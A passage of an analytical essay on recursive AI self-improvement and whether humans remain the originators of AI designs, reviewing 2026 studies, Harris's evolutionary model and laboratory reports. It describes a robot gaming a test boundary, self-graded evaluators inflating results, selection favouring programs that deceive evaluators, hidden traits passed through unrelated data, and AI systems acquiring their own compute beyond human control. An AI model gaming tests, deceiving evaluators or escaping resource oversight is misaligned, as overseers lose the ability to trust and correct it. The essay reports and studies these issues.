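*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) also lets the standard of success change. Its evaluators evolve along with the agents they judge, which include provers and writers of research papers, and each new evaluator must do well on a separate set of data with known correct answers. Panels of reviewers accepted 40.5% of the evolved writers' papers, compared with 21.8% before. But Chen and colleagues note that the panels for both writers and provers included the system's own evolved evaluators. Without the system's own grader on the panel,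 the evolved prover scored 4.03, about the same as a human-engineered one at 4.08. People chose the data with known answers, so they still control the standard indirectly.

It is hard to show that a system has become better at making improvements. Suppose a loop tries 99 changes, none of which helps, and accepts any change that beats the best score so far. Chen and colleagues calculate that, under simple assumptions, it will accept about four by luck, and its reported score will rise. Even a real gain may come from the system reaching a point where progress is easier rather than from a better method.

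The cleanest test of whether an improver has become better gives its earlier and later versions identical systems to work on and the same budget. MetaRSI passed such a test when its original improver raised one copy of a released system by 4.9 points and its updated improver raised another copy by 7.2. In a similar test of AIDE², the two improvers finished at 0.780 and 0.782, and its developers called the result inconclusive. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, only 4 reported such a comparison with matched budgets. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) requires the same evidence for the highest of its four levels.

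Reports can also hide how much people do. In a robotics study that Chen and colleagues describe, the system kept a new skill only after it passed several tests, yet it never succeeded at its target task in 123 rounds. The test for reaching an object used a spherical boundary, and the robot learned to stop exactly on its surface. People also made about two repairs to the surrounding software for every skill change the system accepted. These repairs support the tool view because people kept the process going, but the robot's trick counts against it because the test rewarded a behavior its designers had never thought of.

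### A theory of self-designing AI

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) gives a general model of how people and programs divide the work in these systems. People decide how much computing power each program gets for producing successors, which Harris calls the program's fitness. The programs determine what those successors are like. Harris says we can't control which descendants a program suggests, but we can control whether we run them.

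Call the fitness of program *m* *f*(*m*), and let *Q*(*n*, *m*) be the probability that a successor of *m* is program *n*. The expected amount of *n* in the next generation is then:

next amount of *n* = sum over all *m* of *Q*(*n*, *m*) × *f*(*m*) × current amount of *m*

For example, if people give one program enough computing power for four successors, and the program gives each a three-in-four chance of being design *n*, the expected number of copies of *n* is three. That number depends on both the computing power people provided and the probability the program set.

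In biology, mutations are small and random, and later mutations can reverse them. Harris assumes that AI systems will redesign their successors drastically and never return to an earlier design, so the programs in his model form an endlessly branching tree. On such a tree, fitness doesn't have to rise. Suppose one program has three successors, but each of their lines continues with only one successor per generation. A second program has two successors, and so does every program descended from it. After five generations the first line has 3 programs and the second has 32. Long-run success therefore depends on the average growth of a program's whole line, which Harris calls its lineage exponent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a descendant of the Darwin Gödel Machine described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), uses a similar idea. It chooses which agents to develop partly by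 how well their descendants perform.

Harris proves that fitness will converge on the highest value the programs can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a line of successors just like itself. The second condition prevents a good design from disappearing just because its successors are always different. Only programs that could descend from the first one are reachable, so the founders' choice of a first program restricts everything that follows. But Harris's tree of possible descendants is infinite, and the founders could have inspected only a tiny part of it.

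In this simplified model, programs don't communicate, and they can't adjust how they design successors in response to what people or other programs do. Harris doesn't attribute intentions to the programs, and treats their successors as mechanical results of the code and the hardware. His division between human selection and machine variation therefore doesn't require machines to have a will, so someone who agrees with Samuel about machines could accept it.

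People can contribute substantially to a design by selecting among successors. A person who keeps one of eight successors in each generation could supply up to 30 bits of information over ten generations, enough to pick out one possibility from about a billion. Dog breeders deserve much of the credit for the dachshund's short legs because they kept choosing short-legged dogs, even though they never designed the legs. If an automatic test selects the successors, the person who wrote the test has a weaker claim to credit because they never saw the designs.

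People can also select for something they don't want. Harris shows that if deceiving human evaluators helps a program reproduce more than its real ability alone would, evolution will favour deception as well as ability. People would then have set the standard that rewarded deception, and they may be responsible for that, but no person would have come up with the deceptions. Harris suggests rewarding programs for performance on objective tasks instead of relying on human judgment.

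### Ten generations of inheritance

A simple calculation shows how the founders' influence on a trait could fade. This is an illustration, and nobody has measured these numbers in a real system. Suppose we can score how cautious a model's designs are on a scale from 0 to 100. Each successor gets 0.8 of its score from the model before it and 0.2 from somewhere else:

new score = 0.8 × previous score + 0.2 × other influence

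The first model's weight is 0.8 after one generation, 0.64 after two and about 0.11 (0.8¹⁰) after ten. If the founders had made the first model 10 points more cautious, its tenth successor would be about 1 point more cautious.

The other influence has the remaining weight, about 0.89. Suppose that in every generation people supply this influence by training the new model towards the same target score. Raising that target by 10 points would then raise the tenth successor's score by about 9. People would mostly control the trait, but they would not necessarily be the founders, because those setting the target might have joined the company years later. If each model supplied the other influence by its own choices, the 0.89 would be attributable to the models, whereas if it came from random variation in training, it would not be attributable to anyone.

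In all these cases, the tenth successor would not exist without the founders. That fact alone does not show whether people determined nearly all of its caution or about a tenth of it.

Real traits may not fade at this rate, or at all. A goal that each model copies exactly does not fade, and some differences could grow. If each generation increased a difference by 10%, a 10-point change in the first model would become a change of about 26 points in the tenth successor. Different traits of one system could follow different patterns, so the founders might still determine the tenth successor's purpose when they no longer had much effect on how it designs a wall.

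### A trait that nobody chose to pass on

In the calculation, the trait passes openly from model to model. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can also pass through data that seem unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated and extended the experiments.

The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love an animal, such as wolves, and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They keep only the replies that contain nothing but properly formatted numbers. A "student" model, which never sees the instruction, trains on 10,000 of these replies. The researchers then ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

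Before training, 8.9% of the student's answers mentioned a wolf. After training, up to 50.4% did, although its training data contained only numbers. The figure reached 97.9% when the researchers used a different standard introduction, which identified the student as ChatGPT.

The effect is fragile. It largely disappeared when the introduction used in training differed from the one used in the test. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a form of training that needs fewer computing resources because it adds a small set of adjustable numbers to the model and leaves the original weights alone. The share of wolf answers was 1.0% with a very small set and 10.3% with a very large one, and the effect disappeared when they trained all of the weights. Some models never showed it. The experiments therefore show that models can pass hidden traits to their successors, but don't establish that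 they routinely do.

The preference for wolves in these experiments has an obvious human source, because a researcher wrote the instruction. The teacher only passed it on, as the courier passes on a blueprint, and the researchers hoped it would. The pump case can be changed so that no human specified the preference or meant it to be passed on. Suppose A came out of training with a preference for six-sided flanges, the rims that join a housing to a pipe, and nobody noticed. The engineers then trained B on tables of numbers that A had generated for another purpose, and B now puts six-sided flanges on its housings. Nobody could have found the preference by reading the tables.

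The engineers are a but-for cause of B's preference for six-sided flanges, since they chose to use A's tables. But the same choice would have given B a preference for round flanges if A had preferred those, so the content of the preference comes from A rather than from the engineers' decision. Whether A originated it depends, as with B's ribs, on whether A settled on six sides because they worked, learned them from someone's catalogue, or acquired the preference by accident.

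So critics of the tool argument can't establish that a machine originated something just by showing that no human chose it. The six-sided flange is also a problem for defenders, who would have to say that the engineers originated it by using a table of numbers.

### What the laboratories report

AI companies already use their models to build new ones. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase by May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing spent running models to write code had grown 100-fold in six months. Neither figure measures who supplies the ideas, since a model can write thousands of lines of code to carry out a researcher's plan.

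In a more informative experiment, Anthropic gave Claude agents an open research problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each method's score was the share of a performance gap it closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours of work, for about $18,000. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment. Their result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

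Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone wrong. It gave models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the suggestion of Anthropic's best model to the human's choice 64% of the time. The result shows that the choice of what to try next, which used to be entirely human, is starting to move to the models. But because Anthropic picked moments when the human had gone wrong and used its own model as the judge, the comparison doesn't establish that Claude has better judgment than its researchers.

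The company's description of its current engineering work closely fits B and the engineer, because people supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. The company adds that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals, and that no system can yet design its own successor without help. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which is trying to build such systems, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that he saw a better than 60% chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028.

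Outsiders have less evidence about this. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes asking a publicly available AI system to train the largest language model it could. The system built a small one from scratch, and when he asked for improvements, it tried many. The result was far weaker than the system that made it, mainly because so little computing power was available. But the system had worked out the steps from two general requests, and Conitzer found it striking how little he had to do.

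### Whether the tool view survives

Defenders of the tool view can make three good replies. People still choose the goal, provide the computing power, and have the ability to stop the process.

The reply about goals is the best supported. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman points out that current systems improve only relative to objectives that people supply, such as predicting the next word or writing faster code. This is true of the Darwin Gödel Machine, Anthropic's research agents and, indirectly, the Red Queen Gödel Machine. But the reply doesn't establish who came up with a design, because a goal leaves most of the design open, which is also the weakness of Popa's argument about human goals. It would also fail to explain whose purpose the design serves if a system repeatedly replaced its standard of success with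 no fixed human reference. One test is whether changing the founders' original goal would still change what the latest system pursues. If it wouldn't, their goal no longer explains the system's behaviour, even though their work explains its existence.

Computing power gives people a different kind of control. In Harris's model, it determines which lines of programs continue, so people who look at the programs before allocating it help shape the result. Someone who only pays for the data centre contributes no more to the design than the electricity company does. People would lose their control over selection if a program allocated the computing power, or if AI systems could earn or steal their own. Schmidhuber imagined something similar in 2003, a machine that builds its own hardware.

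The power to stop a system is the counterpart of Calderonio's start button, and it is a strong reason to hold people answerable, because someone who could have halted a dangerous process and didn't will have to explain why. But it shapes the content of a design only if people use it with some understanding. An engineer influences the joints in a design by reading each new design and rejecting those with weak joints, but not by approving everything. Conitzer doubts that oversight will remain meaningful as systems become more capable. He asks whether a judge deciding on bail would ever overrule an AI system that had labelled the defendant high-risk, and expects people to find it even harder to resist a superhuman system arguing that its successor is safe. Anthropic already expects human review to delay development if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it, which would tempt companies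 to review less.

Klainerman also objects, more basically, that nobody has shown self-sustaining improvement. He grants that systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine have improved parts of their own machinery, but compares this with attempts to create life in a laboratory, where chemists can make many of a cell's components but can't get them to keep one another going. In the same way, better tools and faster training code don't amount to a system that keeps improving without people. He expects people to remain the source of the major new ideas in AI for the foreseeable future.

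On present evidence, he is right that nobody has demonstrated a complete loop. Anthropic says the same of its own systems, few studies have isolated gains in a system's ability to make further improvements, and *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) says it is unclear whether existing improvement loops can make frontier AI research more efficient. His prediction about new ideas has less support. He asks what objective a machine could have optimised to discover calculus or quantum mechanics, but natural selection produced the people who discovered both without any such objective.

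A convincing demonstration would answer Klainerman's objection, but it would need several generations of systems, each better at improving than the last when given the same starting point and budget. Researchers would also have to repeat the whole run and get similar results, with nobody choosing new goals or repairing the software along the way.

A demonstration of AI self-improvement would settle much less about the origin of designs than either side might expect. B added ribs to the first housing without improving itself, so the failure of every such demonstration would not make the engineers the source of the ribs. And if a demonstration succeeded, the tenth successor could still copy its housing from a drawing that a human engineer made decades earlier.
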